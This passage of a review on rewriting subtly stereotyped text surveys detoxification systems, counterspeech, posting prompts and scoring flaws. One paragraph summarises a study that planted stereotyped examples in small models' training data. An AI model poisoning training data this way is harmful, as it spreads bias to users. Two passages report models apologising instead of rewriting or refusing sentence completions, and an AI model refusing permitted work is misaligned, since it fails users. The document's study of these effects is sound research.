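| T5 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| BART | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
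| LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) | Not reported | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Explaining the implied meaning first helped LLaMA-2, the largest model, but made both smaller models worse. Their rewrites moved further from the original, and BART's content similarity fell from 0.52 to 0.38 when it had to explain as well as follow an instruction. This may be because a small model writes a poor explanation and then bases its rewrite on it.

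The highest joint score, 0.60, went to a LLaMA-2 model that was trained on ParaDetox's human rewrites and gave no explanations. It kept much more of the original meaning than the model that explained first, but a toxicity classifier passed only 73% of its rewrites, compared with 96% for the explaining model. Khondaker and colleagues chose the explaining model for DetoxLLM because they consider removing toxicity more important than avoiding a few changes in meaning.

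A high pass rate can be misleading, though. The ordinary chat version of LLaMA-2, with no detoxification training, had the highest rate at 98%, but it often passed by apologising that it couldn't fulfil the request. Its joint score was only 0.20.

### The warning about changed meaning

ParaDetox excludes texts that nobody could detoxify without changing the meaning, but Khondaker and colleagues kept such texts for DetoxLLM. The model is trained to produce a harmless version anyway, and a second model, a small classifier trained on ChatGPT's judgments, is meant to alert the user when the meaning has changed.

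Khondaker and colleagues tested this detector on two groups of sentences paired with their rewrites. The first group was human rewrites from ParaDetox. For the second, DetoxLLM rewrote sentences that ParaDetox's workers had marked as impossible to detoxify, and the researchers counted all of these rewrites as changing the meaning. The detector classified 83% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79% for the best existing paraphrase detector.

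Such a detector would probably accept a rewrite that keeps the stereotype, such as "Girls aren't keen on maths", and warn the user about one that removes it, such as "One of my pupils doesn't like maths". ParaDetox's meaning check would do much the same. The warning is still fair to the writer, who did say something else. But if the system also had the implied statement, it could show the writer whether the edit had removed only the claim about girls or something harmless as well.

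### How people and classifiers rated DetoxLLM

Four fluent English speakers, working in teams of two, graded rewrites of 200 texts. They gave one of the top two grades to 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites and 40.6% of those from the BART model trained on ParaDetox. BART trained on the new training pairs, without explanations, reached 65.6%. Most of the improvement seems to come from those pairs, because explanations and a much larger model together added only about two percentage points.

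Two annotators also graded DetoxLLM's explanations for 100 texts. They gave 86% of the explanations the top grade for relevance, 69% for comprehensiveness and 70% for being convincing, by which Khondaker and colleagues meant that a user would agree to alter the text. However, the annotators hadn't written the texts, and someone who meant a remark as a compliment may be harder to persuade.

In their test closest to implicit toxicity, Khondaker and colleagues had several models rewrite statements from ToxiGen's test set that people had rated above 3 out of 5 for toxicity. They then ran two classifiers on the rewrites, one from the ParaDetox project and one from the ToxiGen project. By this measure, the ParaDetox model's rewrites were the most toxic, BART's were less toxic, and those from the LLaMA-2 model that gives explanations were the least toxic.

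Khondaker and colleagues conclude that DetoxLLM does more than find and remove toxic words, which is probably true, since it rewrites whole sentences. But a classifier can pass a rewrite because it fails to detect the stereotype, or because the new sentence is about something else. The people who graded the 200 texts could have caught both problems, but those texts didn't come from ToxiGen.

Despite the ranking, Khondaker and colleagues concede in their limitations section that their models can be vulnerable to implicit toxicity and still produce toxic content, and they advise caution before deploying DetoxLLM. Their evidence is stronger for disguised swear words. In a small test of 15 texts with words like "f#ck", DetoxLLM produced 12 harmless rewrites that kept the meaning, compared with 8 for BART and 2 for the ParaDetox model.

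### Describing how a sentence sounds

A model can also analyse a sentence without stating what it implies. In their study of nine languages, Dementieva and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each sentence before rewriting it:

1. GPT-4 rates how toxic the sentence is and picks words from a list, such as "condescending" or "playful", for its tone, language and sentiment.
2. A clustering algorithm, which puts sentences with similar descriptions together, assigns the sentence to one of three groups.
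3. GPT-4 receives the sentence again, along with its toxicity level, its group and an example of a rewrite, and produces a new version.

In English, the first group is hostile and vulgar, and removing the profanity is usually enough. The second is condescending or derogatory, may show gender or racial bias, and needs more rephrasing. The third is casual and needs only a small adjustment, such as adding a polite expression.

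Most stereotypes would fall into the second group, and recognising that they need more than a deletion improves on a toxicity lexicon. But "Girls don't like maths" and "Old people can't learn" could both be described as "dismissive", although they need different edits. The analysis prompt includes an instruction to describe the sentence's context and intent, which might bring out the implied claim, but the printed rewriting prompt has no place for that information. The rewriting prompt also calls for a neutral or casual sentence "without changing the meaning", so a model that followed it closely would keep the stereotype.

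The results were mixed even on the vulgar sentences in the test. Compared with a prompt that only gave examples, the new method raised the joint score in seven of the nine languages, but the average rose only from 0.324 to 0.331. In English the score fell from 0.475 to 0.326. The English rewrites passed the toxicity classifier more often (0.985 against 0.807), but content similarity fell from 0.865 to 0.682, and overlap with the human rewrites also fell.

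*UnBias-Plus* marks each biased passage in a text and gives its type of bias, a severity score, an explanation and a replacement. It also rewrites the whole text. Writers can see the reason for each edit and reject any that seem wrong. Marking passages would work well for a phrase like "for a Black girl", but in "Girls don't like maths" the tool would have to mark the whole sentence.

Its developers tested two versions on 350 samples of news text, half of them biased, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. By its scoring, the larger version (8 billion parameters) removed 60.6% of the bias and the smaller one (4 billion) removed 57.5%. The smaller version found more of the biased words (85% against 71%) but made more unnecessary changes to unbiased text. The developers reported no measure of whether the explanations identified the right implication. They acknowledge that small models may miss subtle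 framing and recommend that people review the results.

### Keeping the group and topic but dropping the generalisation

The most specific instructions come from *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), though its purpose was to make language models less prone to gender stereotypes. The project used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write pairs of stereotypes and fair statements for training the models.

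The model first reduces each example to a short record of the group, the stereotype and the topic. In this step, an insult to one woman doesn't count as a stereotype about women, and the model has to describe the belief as something people assume, not as a fact. It then writes a fair sentence about the same group and topic without the generalisation. The instructions forbid repeating the stereotype, reversing it or disparaging another group.

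The prompt includes five examples. Four of them appear below in shortened form, and the last column is an interpretation.

| Stereotype | Fair version | What happened to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Women lack technical competence | Women can have technical expertise and solve complex problems independently | The new sentence contradicts the writer |
| Women are naturally suited to nursing | Suitability for nursing depends on skills and training | The topic remains but women are gone |
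| Boys are naturally disruptive at school | Boys can behave responsibly, and their behaviour varies | The complaint about behaviour is gone |
| Men should remain unemotional | People of any gender may express emotion | A rule for men becomes a permission for everyone |

Only the first and third of these keep the group, despite the instruction. The first also does poorly when checked against the implied claim. "Women can have technical expertise" is true, but people rarely say this unless somebody has doubted it, much as "some of the women are good engineers" implies that others aren't.

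These sentences may be good training material, but they reply to a stereotype more than they rewrite it. A teacher who wrote "Boys are naturally disruptive at school" after a bad afternoon might accept "The boys in my class were disruptive today" as a rewrite. It keeps the complaint and drops the claim about boys in general, but a model could write it only if its input mentioned the afternoon.

In another step of the same project, closer to ordinary rewriting, Lan and colleagues had DeepSeek check answers that other models had written, with a few related stereotypes listed beside each answer. The stereotypes served as stated claims to check the text against. DeepSeek could keep an answer or make the smallest edit that removed a gender assumption, and it had to leave out any commentary about fairness. In the examples, it keeps a description of a female engineer because the task had asked for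 one, and it rewrites a description of a nurse that stressed maternal warmth and gave her little clinical authority.

Lan and colleagues measured bias in the models they trained on the fair sentences and edited answers, but didn't score the sentences and answers themselves. The models became somewhat less biased after training. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, one model preferred the more stereotypical sentence 55.6% of the time, down from 59.1% (50% is ideal). The project covers only stereotypes about women and men.

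### Language models that revise their own output

A language model can also check and revise its own text as it writes. In the framework that *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* describes, the model first compiles a list of words that often appear in its own toxic output. Whenever it writes one of these words, it classifies the text so far as toxic or not, and rewrites the text if it is toxic.

The check that follows the word list can consider context, but it only runs on sentences that contain a listed word. One model's five-word list was "hate", "lazy", "terrible", "dumb" and "stupid". Another's included "not", because of phrases such as "not capable of being civilized". Listing "not" would catch some stereotypes, but also a great many harmless sentences. The main experiments used lists of 50 words, which would trigger more checks but still miss many insinuations.

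The model also never generates a statement of what is wrong with the original text. Its rewriting prompt contains an example in which "These students are lazy and don't want to work" becomes "These students may benefit from additional motivation and support to reach their full potential". This is kinder, but it still implies that the students lack motivation. If the model had first written "these students lack motivation" as the implied meaning, the check would have rejected this rewrite.

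The researchers used the original and rewritten texts to train each model to prefer the harmless versions, then gave it prompts from ToxiGen. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of toxic continuations fell from 33.7% to 8.0%. Training the same model on DetoxLLM's pairs lowered it only to 17.2%. These figures come from Perspective, which would probably give the sentence about motivation a low toxicity score.

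The researchers also had the models reason step by step about a safe response before giving it. Between 0.07% and 1.25% of these responses were toxic, depending on the model, compared with none of the framework's rewrites. They conclude that reasoning first isn't enough, though the differences are tiny.

How well a model can check itself depends on whether it recognises implicit toxicity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 at telling toxic from harmless text in ToxiGen. On the tweets in Latent Hatred, it scored 0.69 before the training and 0.71 after it. HateBERT showed a similar gap between the two datasets.

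*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) has models state the stereotype explicitly. It adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, turning each into three steps. In the technique closest to rewriting, the model identifies the stereotype, explains why it may be wrong and replaces it. For "Women are too emotional to be good leaders", the replacement is "Leadership ability depends on skills, experience, and judgment, not someone's gender".

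They compared several ways of applying the steps, using 50 sentence openings that models tend to complete with stereotypes. GPT-5.5 graded the completions from 0 to 2 for stereotyping and for refusing or evading the task. The last column comes from a separate count of completions in which the model wrote out labelled steps. All figures are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no worked example in the prompt.

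| Condition | What the model does | Stereotyping | Refusal or evasion | Wrote out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Completes the sentence | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Revise | Completes it, then applies the steps to its own answer | 0.48 | 0.34 | 10% |
| Train | Completes it after training on examples of the steps | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Show | Receives the steps before it answers | 0.04 | 1.90 | 98% |
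| Train and show | Combines the training with the steps in the prompt | 0.14 | 1.42 | 94% |
| Train and revise | Combines the training with a revision | 0.04 | 1.94 | 58% |

Revision alone barely reduced stereotyping. Showing the model the steps in advance almost eliminated it, and so did combining training with revision, but in both conditions the model nearly always refused or evaded the task. Judging by the last column, the model with the steps in its prompt often analysed the stereotype but apparently never completed the sentence, so there was no completion that could be stereotyped.

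A rewriting system could avoid some of this by asking a model for the implied statement and the rewrite separately, and showing the user only the rewrite. A larger, more recent model might also be better at doing the analysis and then returning to the rewrite.

Revision looked much better on standard bias tests. Raj and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks, and the two conditions with revision had the best average ranks for every model. On CrowS-Pairs, revision lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's preference for stereotypical sentences from 65% to 46%. But these benchmarks measure which answer a model chooses or how probable it rates given sentences, so they don't test whether it can write a better sentence. Revision also roughly doubled the time the model took.

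In another test, the models completed openings such as "The Black person was regarded as". The unmodified model completed one with "an outcast in their community", while the revising model's version described a "highly accomplished, intelligent, and respected individual". A classifier rated the first negative and the second positive. If someone had written the first sentence to describe how their neighbours treated them, this change would have removed their report of discrimination.

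## What a rewrite should keep, and when to reply or leave the text alone

Once an editor knows what a sentence implies about a group, they have to decide what else in it to keep. Some sentences contain nothing beyond that implication, and others shouldn't change.

### The parts of a message

A message usually has a topic, a factual claim, an attitude and a purpose, such as giving advice, complaining or making a joke. A demeaning message also states or implies a claim about a group. The table divides three invented sentences into these parts.

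| Part | "Get a man to look at the car before you buy it" | "The immigrants on my street leave their rubbish everywhere" | "Women are shallow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Buying a used car | Rubbish in the street | Women |
| Factual claim | The car may have faults | There is rubbish, and certain neighbours leave it there | None apart from the stereotype |
| Attitude | Concern for the buyer | Annoyance at the mess, perhaps dislike of immigrants | Contempt |
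| Purpose | Advice | Complaint | To run women down |
| Claim about a group | Women can't judge a car | Immigrants don't look after the place they live in | Women are shallow |

A rewrite can easily drop the claim about women from the advice, which is just as useful without it. The complaint is harder to rewrite because the factual claim and the slight are about the same people, and the writer may have seen them leave the rubbish. "Women are shallow" contains only the stereotype.

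### Four possible edits and what they cost

An editor could delete the group, limit the generalisation, turn the assumption into an open question or keep only the purpose.

| Edit | Advice | Complaint | Stereotype alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the group | "Get someone to look at the car before you buy it" | "People on my street leave their rubbish everywhere" | "People are shallow" |
| Limit the generalisation | "Get a man who knows about cars to look at it before you buy it" | "Some of the immigrants on my street leave their rubbish everywhere" | "Some women are shallow" |
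| Ask an open question | "Does it take a man to judge a car?" | "Is it the immigrants on my street who leave rubbish everywhere?" | "Are women shallow?" |
| Keep only the purpose | "Get a mechanic to look at the car before you buy it" | "I'm sick of all the rubbish on my street" | Nothing is left |

Deleting the group works well for the advice. "Someone" is a little vague, since the writer presumably meant a person who understands cars, but the buyer can still follow the advice. In the edited complaint, the writer accuses the whole street, including neighbours they have no quarrel with. "People are shallow" is a new opinion that the writer may not hold.

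Limiting the generalisation preserves the most of the original, including the complaint's factual claim. But "some of the immigrants" still suggests that the rubbish is connected to their being immigrants, and "a man who knows about cars" excludes a woman who knows just as much. Gunturi and colleagues found that words like "usually" and "most" were typical of posts containing microaggressions. One such post claimed that Black people "usually" name their children after things they can't afford. Here, "usually" makes the claim sound like the writer's own observation, which may make it more convincing.

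Rewriting a remark as an open question removes its advice or complaint but often keeps the slight. In the same study, "why" was one of the words that most strongly marked a post as a microaggression, and a question like "Why do immigrants leave rubbish everywhere?" presupposes that they do. Yes-or-no questions don't presuppose the answer, but they can still demean. Black participants in the study's workshop objected to "Do black people find it hard to swim?", while non-Black participants overlooked the stereotype behind it.

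Keeping only the purpose gives the best version of the advice, though "mechanic" is a guess. It also gives a fair version of the complaint if the writer only wanted to vent. If the writer wanted the council to act, the edit removes the information about who is responsible. "Number 14 keeps leaving rubbish on the pavement" would be better, but only the writer can supply the house number.

None of the four edits works for "Women are shallow". A rewriter could change it to "I had a disappointing date", but would be inventing a date that the original doesn't mention.

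### Whether politer wording makes a stereotype worse

When a detoxifier changes "Girls are crap at maths" to "Girls are bad at maths", it may do more harm than good. The writer can present the new sentence as a reasonable opinion, and anyone who objects risks looking oversensitive.

The workshop by Gunturi and colleagues gives some support for this argument. Six Black and nine non-Black participants judged whether posts were microaggressions. One post asked why Black people are so good at sports and suggested that they must be "naturally athletic". All the Black participants called it a microaggression, but two non-Black participants disagreed because the phrase sounded positive. Non-Black participants also tended to miss slights that came with a disclaimer such as "I don't mean to be racist", which Black participants treated as a warning sign. The group was small and came from one university,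 but the results suggest that pleasant wording can hide a slight from people who might otherwise have supported its target.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested milder wording more directly in *HateBuffer*, where 80 people moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. Some saw the original comments. Others saw versions with the target group hidden or the offensive expressions softened, and one group could click to reveal the originals. People who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, but their decisions were about as accurate as everyone else's, and the groups that saw softened expressions missed slightly fewer hateful comments. Ordinary readers may well miss more, because they aren't looking for hate as these moderators were.

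Some researchers defend softening as a first step. In *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization*, Masud, Bedi and colleagues (2022) describe a system they built to suggest a less hateful version of a post without trying to make it harmless. They argue that demanding a completely inoffensive post may backfire, and that banned users often move to platforms with fewer rules. Their annotators rated hatefulness from 1 to 10, and a rewrite only had to score 5 or less. In one pair, a call to hang or shoot an immigrant (8) becomes "This immigrant should be punished" (4). In another, a joke about not being able to shoot women (6) becomes one about not being able to speak to them (3).

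These rewrites remove the violence, which is a real gain, but keep the hostility to the group. Masud and colleagues accept that people could call the new versions hateful, but argue that milder posts spread less. A model they trained on Reddit predicted fewer comments for the softened versions. However, the model used only the text, and a post with fewer comments may also have fewer people challenging it.

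### Whether a prompt makes writers reconsider

A better defence of rewriting is that a suggestion gives the writer a moment to think. The best evidence comes from a Twitter experiment with 219,052 users. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a message that appeared when someone was about to post an offensive reply. Users could review the reply and edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. The message didn't suggest any wording.

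Over six weeks, users who could receive the prompt posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, while their total number of replies didn't change significantly. They posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers then compared the old and new wording of 100 revised replies:

- 37% had become less offensive.
- 60% were equally offensive. Many of these had no real change, and in others the writer had only disguised a swear word with asterisks.
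- 3% had become more offensive.

If that sample is typical, writers who were asked to reconsider a reply made it less offensive about 8% of the time and cancelled it slightly more often. For a sentence like "Women are shallow", cancelling may be the best result available.

The prompt also seems to have had some effect on later behaviour. About 13% fewer users in the prompted group than in the control group went on to write five or more offensive replies during the experiment. But people became more likely to ignore the prompt the more they saw it. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, though the experiment's size and random assignment make the main result fairly convincing.

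A prompt is much less certain to work for stereotypes. Twitter's classifier screened for threats, sexual harassment and attacks on individuals. Someone who has just sworn at a stranger probably knows it was rude, but someone who has written "Get a man to look at the car" may not see the problem. The prompt would have to explain the implied claim, and the writer might disagree with the explanation.

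Longer conversations don't necessarily work better. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with seven large Reddit communities and 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments, inviting them to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot. Toxic behaviour did not change significantly over the following month compared with a control group. A prompt before posting may work better because the writer can still change the message.

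### Answering the stereotype

Counterspeech suits "Women are shallow" better than any of the four edits because it can contradict the writer without pretending to speak for them. In *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of answering an implied stereotype. The replies below are shortened from theirs.

| Strategy | Reply to "Women are shallow" |
|---|---|
| Point to another group | Many men are shallow too |
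| Point to other qualities | Many women are intelligent and profound |
| Give counterexamples | Think of women philosophers, scientists and writers |
| Explain the stereotype's origins | A history of sexism has kept this false belief going |
| Broaden the view | Women have all sorts of personalities, as every group does |
| Denounce | That is a false and hurtful generalisation |

They wrote one reply of each kind to each of ten stereotypes from Social Bias Frames and asked crowd workers to choose the two most convincing. Counting both choices, workers most often picked other qualities, followed by broadening, counterexamples and origins. Broadening was the most common first choice and denouncing the least common. The preferred strategy also depended on the stereotype. Broadening was popular for "women are shallow", but nobody chose it for a stereotype about feminists.

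The workers judged the replies as if they were moderating content, so they didn't necessarily believe the stereotypes themselves. To get closer to actual persuasion, Mun and colleagues looked at comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a delta to comments that change their mind. Broadening was more common in comments with a delta than in those without one (68.8% vs. 64.1%), while denouncing was less common (32.6% vs. 36.1%).

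These differences are small, and GPT-4 did the labelling. Its labels matched the researchers' own least well on broadening and denouncing (0.52 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect), the two strategies with the clearest results. The findings agree with what the crowd workers preferred, but they aren't strong evidence on their own.

GPT-4 also wrote its own replies, which included denunciations more often than human replies did. On ChangeMyView posts, 56% of its replies included a denunciation, compared with 33% of the human comments that earned a delta. It gave counterexamples less often (32% compared with 44%). On a set of shorter, more hostile messages, 97% of its replies denounced the message, compared with 48% of the human-written ones. The prompt only asked for help responding to a harmful post. Asking for a particular strategy or using a current model might have produced better replies.

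### Fitting the reply to the stereotype

*Deconstructing Stereotypes* tests whether a model replies better when its prompt describes how the stereotype works. The researchers took 496 hateful messages in English, with human translations into Spanish and Italian. Besides labelling how broad each stereotype was, annotators chose the kind of trait it ascribed to the group from six categories, such as intellectual inferiority or being an economic drain. Models then wrote replies from four kinds of prompt, which contained:

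- the message alone
- the message and its implied statement
- the message and the annotations
- the message, the implied statement and the annotations

Three native speakers of each language compared replies that the model Ministral wrote to 25 messages and voted for the best. Of their 225 votes, 133 went to replies from the prompt with everything, 71 to those from the prompt with only the annotations, 11 to those from the message alone and 10 to those from the message with its implied statement. The full prompt won in every language, though only by 33 votes to 31 in Spanish. Its replies had an average rating out of 5 of 4.63 in English, 4.34 in Spanish and 4.68 in Italian, compared with 3.89, 3.57 and 3.82 for the message alone.

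Surprisingly, the implied statement didn't help by itself, even though it identifies the claim the reply should answer. Perhaps the model could already infer it, because most of the messages were openly hateful. In English, annotators classed only 41 messages as implicit hate and 95 stereotypes as implicit. Replies to implicit stereotypes generally scored lower, but they also improved when the prompt included the annotations.

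The scores may partly reflect length. Raters judged factuality by the number of specific facts and cogency partly by the number of arguments, and both favour a longer reply. In a printed example about abortion, the full prompt's reply is much longer than the one based on the message alone. It also denies that a woman who has an abortion is a "criminal", although the message used a sexist insult and never called her a criminal. The model probably took the word from the category "moral and criminal threat". Rebutting an accusation nobody made can introduce a new stereotype.

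The annotations also came from people, whereas a working system would have to predict them. The raters only estimated how persuasive the replies would be. Still, the votes are one-sided enough to suggest that people prefer replies based on a description of the stereotype's structure.

A tool could also reply to the writer privately and suggest new wording at the same time. *Alternative Speech* (2024) proposes this combination, but it surveyed only nine people, who judged responses to 18 hateful statements. They were frequent internet users who had come across hate speech, not the people who wrote it.

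### Posts that recount a microaggression

Some posts repeat a demeaning remark to object to it, such as "A man at work told me I'm pretty for a Black girl." Deleting "for a Black girl" would remove the writer's complaint and leave a report of a compliment.

Gunturi and colleagues studied how to distinguish posts that commit a racial microaggression ("acts") from posts that recount one ("recalls"). They collected 2,000 acts and 1,264 recalls about Black people, mostly from Reddit. The two share many themes, including crime, appearance and sport. Writers use the first person in both, but in acts they often use it to defend themselves ("I'm not a racist, but") and in recalls to describe themselves. Recalls more often use the past tense and mention a workplace, a friend or a particular city. Many also contain the phrase "only Black", which would lose its meaning if a system deleted the names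 of groups.

Their best classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, identified 95.4% of test posts correctly, compared with between 55% and 73% for simpler classifiers. This suggests that a rewriter could check for recalls before editing, but the way the researchers collected the posts probably made the task easier. They searched for acts with phrases like "black people" and for recalls with phrases like "As a black woman", and only four of the Reddit forums supplied both. The classifier could have learned the search phrases and the habits of each forum. It also never had to recognise posts that were neither acts nor recalls, and most posts are neither.

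Mistaking someone's account of a microaggression for a microaggression does particular harm because it silences the person who experienced it. Gunturi and colleagues cite reports that Facebook and Nextdoor removed Black users' posts about racism. News reports, court records and counterspeech also need protection from this mistake, since they often have to quote what they describe.

### Rewriting with the conversation in view

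The previous message can show whether a sentence needs editing. "Your English is so good", for example, is a slight if it answers "I grew up in Leeds". But most rewriters receive only one sentence at a time.

Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Take This Out of Context!*, had GPT-3.5 and a smaller model rewrite messages with and without the preceding text as input. For detoxification, that text was the previous message in a conversation. Crowd workers then compared the two versions of 90 toxic messages while looking at the conversation. They found the version written with context more natural and fitting about 50% of the time and the other version about 20%, and the rest were ties. The workers also thought context helped preserve the intended meaning.

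In one example, someone asks what people would do in a zombie apocalypse, and another person jokes, with a swear word, that they would kill themselves. Given only the reply, the model turned the joke into an apparent cry for help: "I am feeling overwhelmed and hopeless, so I'll die". Given the question as well, it produced "I'd rather not think about a zombie apocalypse", which is much closer to what the person meant but isn't funny.

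Context can also lead a model to discard the original message. When someone complained of a dry throat and received a crude sexual joke in reply, the model with context rewrote the joke as "I hope you feel better soon", which is kind but has a different purpose.

Yerukola and colleagues chose messages that three toxicity classifiers all scored as highly toxic, so their test doesn't show how much context helps with subtle slights. Context may help more with these, since a remark like "Your English is so good" contains no offensive word to signal the problem. But one earlier message often won't reveal the relationship between two people, which can matter just as much.

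### Suggestions and automatic replacement

A platform could replace demeaning sentences automatically, but readers would then judge writers by the platform's words. The target of a remark would also lose the evidence of it. Deleting a post is more obviously censorship, but it doesn't attribute a new opinion to the writer. An automatic system would also mistakenly alter some posts that recount demeaning remarks, and the writers might not notice.

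Automatic replacement is easier to defend when it doesn't change what users post, as when it edits the output of a company's chatbot. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) mentions another such use, a streaming service that replaces abusive words so that children can watch. The moderation tool that Park and colleagues tested is also reasonable, because moderators can click to see the original and the public never sees the altered version.

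Dale and colleagues' preference for suggestions makes sense for people's own posts, because the author can refuse them. The Twitter experiment is also encouraging, because its prompt didn't seem to make people post less overall. But people may not refuse suggestions, even when they have the option. In *Reactive Writers*, a 2026 study of people writing with AI, participants readily accepted suggestions they only loosely agreed with, and some accepted suggestions as long as they didn't contradict their argument. Someone in a hurry might accept "People on my street leave their rubbish everywhere" without noticing that they are accusing everyone on the street.

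Feedback on a draft may leave more of the thinking to the writer than suggested text does. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), an experiment with AI tools for online discussion, participants said feedback on their comments made them reflect more, although some found it tiring. They liked how quickly they could reply with suggested text, but some found the text impersonal.

A tool for subtle stereotypes could therefore first show the writer what readers may infer, and offer new wording only if the writer asks. It should also show what the new wording leaves out, which is more useful than DetoxLLM's general warning that the meaning has changed. For the complaint about rubbish, it could prompt the writer to specify which neighbours they mean. For "Women are shallow", it could prompt the writer to explain what led to the remark, then let them decide whether to post it.

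## How rewrites are scored, and what the scores miss

The usual measure of rewrite quality is the joint score J, which multiplies style accuracy, content similarity and fluency. On implicit toxicity, a system that changes nothing tends to get the highest J.

### Why an unchanged copy wins

The table gives the scores of three outputs for "Girls don't like maths". The component scores are toy values, chosen to be plausible for a classifier that does not flag the original.

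| Output | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Girls don't like maths" (unchanged) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "Girls aren't keen on maths" | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| "One of my pupils doesn't like maths" | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Only the last output removes the stereotype, yet it ranks lowest. It gains 0.03 on style but loses 0.30 on similarity because it says something different from the original.

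A copy always has a similarity of 1. If the outputs are equally fluent, a rewrite therefore beats the copy only when

STA(rewrite) × SIM(rewrite) > STA(copy)

For the real repair, the left side is 0.98 × 0.70, or about 0.69. The repair would score higher only if the classifier gave the original a toxicity probability above 0.31.

The classifier usually detects explicit toxicity. It might give an unchanged "Girls are crap at maths" 0.05 for style, which would make J about 0.05, and almost any clean rewrite will score higher. But J is still higher for the wrong rewrite, the one that keeps the stereotype. "Girls are bad at maths", with toy scores of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, gets 0.79, while "One of my pupils is bad at maths" gets 0.65 if its scores match those of the repair in the table.

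Unchanged copies also outscored GPT-4 and the overall top-ranked system in Amharic in PAN's 2025 competition. The test sentences were explicitly toxic, but the classifier was weak in Amharic and gave copies a style score of 0.73, compared with 0.53 in English. Dementieva and colleagues report a joint score of 0.461 for the Amharic copies, 0.446 for the top-ranked system and 0.412 for GPT-4. The top-ranked system did better than the copies on style (0.895), but its losses on similarity and fluency outweighed that gain. In English, it scored 0.734 and the copies scored 0.353.

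### How classifiers score implicit toxicity

How often this happens depends on how classifiers score implicit toxicity. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports average toxicity scores of 0.89 for ParaDetox, 0.33 for ToxiGen and 0.41 for Latent Hatred, the three datasets used to test a method of steering language models. At first sight, the classifier seems to miss most implicit toxicity.

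Harmless items may explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues started with 3,747 harmless and 2,767 toxic statements from ToxiGen, and half of the Latent Hatred material was harmless. They don't say which items the averages cover. If the averages cover everything and the harmless items all scored 0, the toxic items would average 0.79 in ToxiGen and 0.81 in Latent Hatred, not far below ParaDetox. These figures are the extreme case, because harmless sentences that mention minorities often score well above 0. ParaDetox was also bound to score high, because its builders used a classifier to select the sentences.

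In Hallinan and colleagues' test, the unedited remarks from microaggressions.com averaged 0.27 on Perspective. This is better evidence because someone had reported each remark as a slight, so harmless filler can't explain the low average.

A study of data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data, provides similar evidence. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) trained small language models on ordinary instructions plus a few planted examples, each pairing a prompt in African American English with a reply that expressed a stereotype about Black people. They then scored the models' new replies with Detoxify, a freely available toxicity classifier, and asked GPT-4o whether the replies reflected any of ten stereotypes.

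After the Qwen model was poisoned with 50 examples planted among 15,000 ordinary ones, its replies to prompts in African American English scored 0.88 on Detoxify, apparently out of 100, down from 0.95 before. Detoxify therefore registered no harm, but GPT-4o marked 38% of the replies as stereotyped.

However, Abbas and colleagues give no comparable GPT-4o figure for the unpoisoned Qwen model, so some of the 38% may be false alarms. GPT-4o was given a list of stereotypes and may have found them too readily. Qwen also sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its Detoxify scores. The study shows that the two measures can disagree widely, but it doesn't show how many of the replies a reader would have found demeaning.

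Jigsaw has announced that it will end Perspective, one of the main classifiers used to score rewrites, after 2026. Anyone who wants to compare a new system with MaRCo will then have to rescore MaRCo's rewrites with another classifier, because scores from different classifiers aren't interchangeable.

### A current system tested with a word list

*AMEND*, the 2026 system that writes three candidate rewrites and has the same small model grade them, shows how scoring can exclude implicit toxicity at every stage. Its word list keeps "Girls don't like maths" out of the test, and its style score, which only checks for listed words, would be the same for the stereotype and its repair. The program itself has three more obstacles:

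1. It first asks the model how toxic the sentence is. When the answer is "safe", it skips the rewriting.
2. If the model does notice the stereotype, candidates still have to reach the minimum meaning score of 0.72. The model gives this score after checking whether the facts, the people mentioned and the writer's intent are the same.
3. A second attempt takes place only if the model can point to toxic words that remain.

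The meaning check matters most, because it can overrule a correct judgment about toxicity. *AMEND* ranks the candidates that pass by

U = 0.55(1 − T) + 0.30S + 0.15F

where T is toxicity, S is the preservation of meaning and F is fluency. Suppose the model recognises some of the harm and gives these toy scores:

| Candidate | T | S | F | U | Passes the meaning check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Girls aren't keen on maths" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | Yes |
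| "One of my pupils doesn't like maths" | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.85 | No |

The repair has the higher U, but the program has already discarded it. The check counts losing a stereotype and losing a useful fact as the same fault.

The style score also produces an odd result on explicit text, where a baseline that only masked the listed words got a perfect 1.00, ahead of *AMEND*'s 0.88. The baseline lost overall because its sentences were full of gaps.

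In an early test of 100 sentences, the program picked the candidate with the smallest changes 57% of the time and the full paraphrase 7% of the time. That preference makes sense for sentences that someone selected because they contain a rude word, but it is weak evidence about sentences that need a new subject or verb. *AMEND* acknowledges that its measures don't fully capture implicit toxicity and recommends adding trained classifiers and human judges.

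### Training the classifier on implicit toxicity

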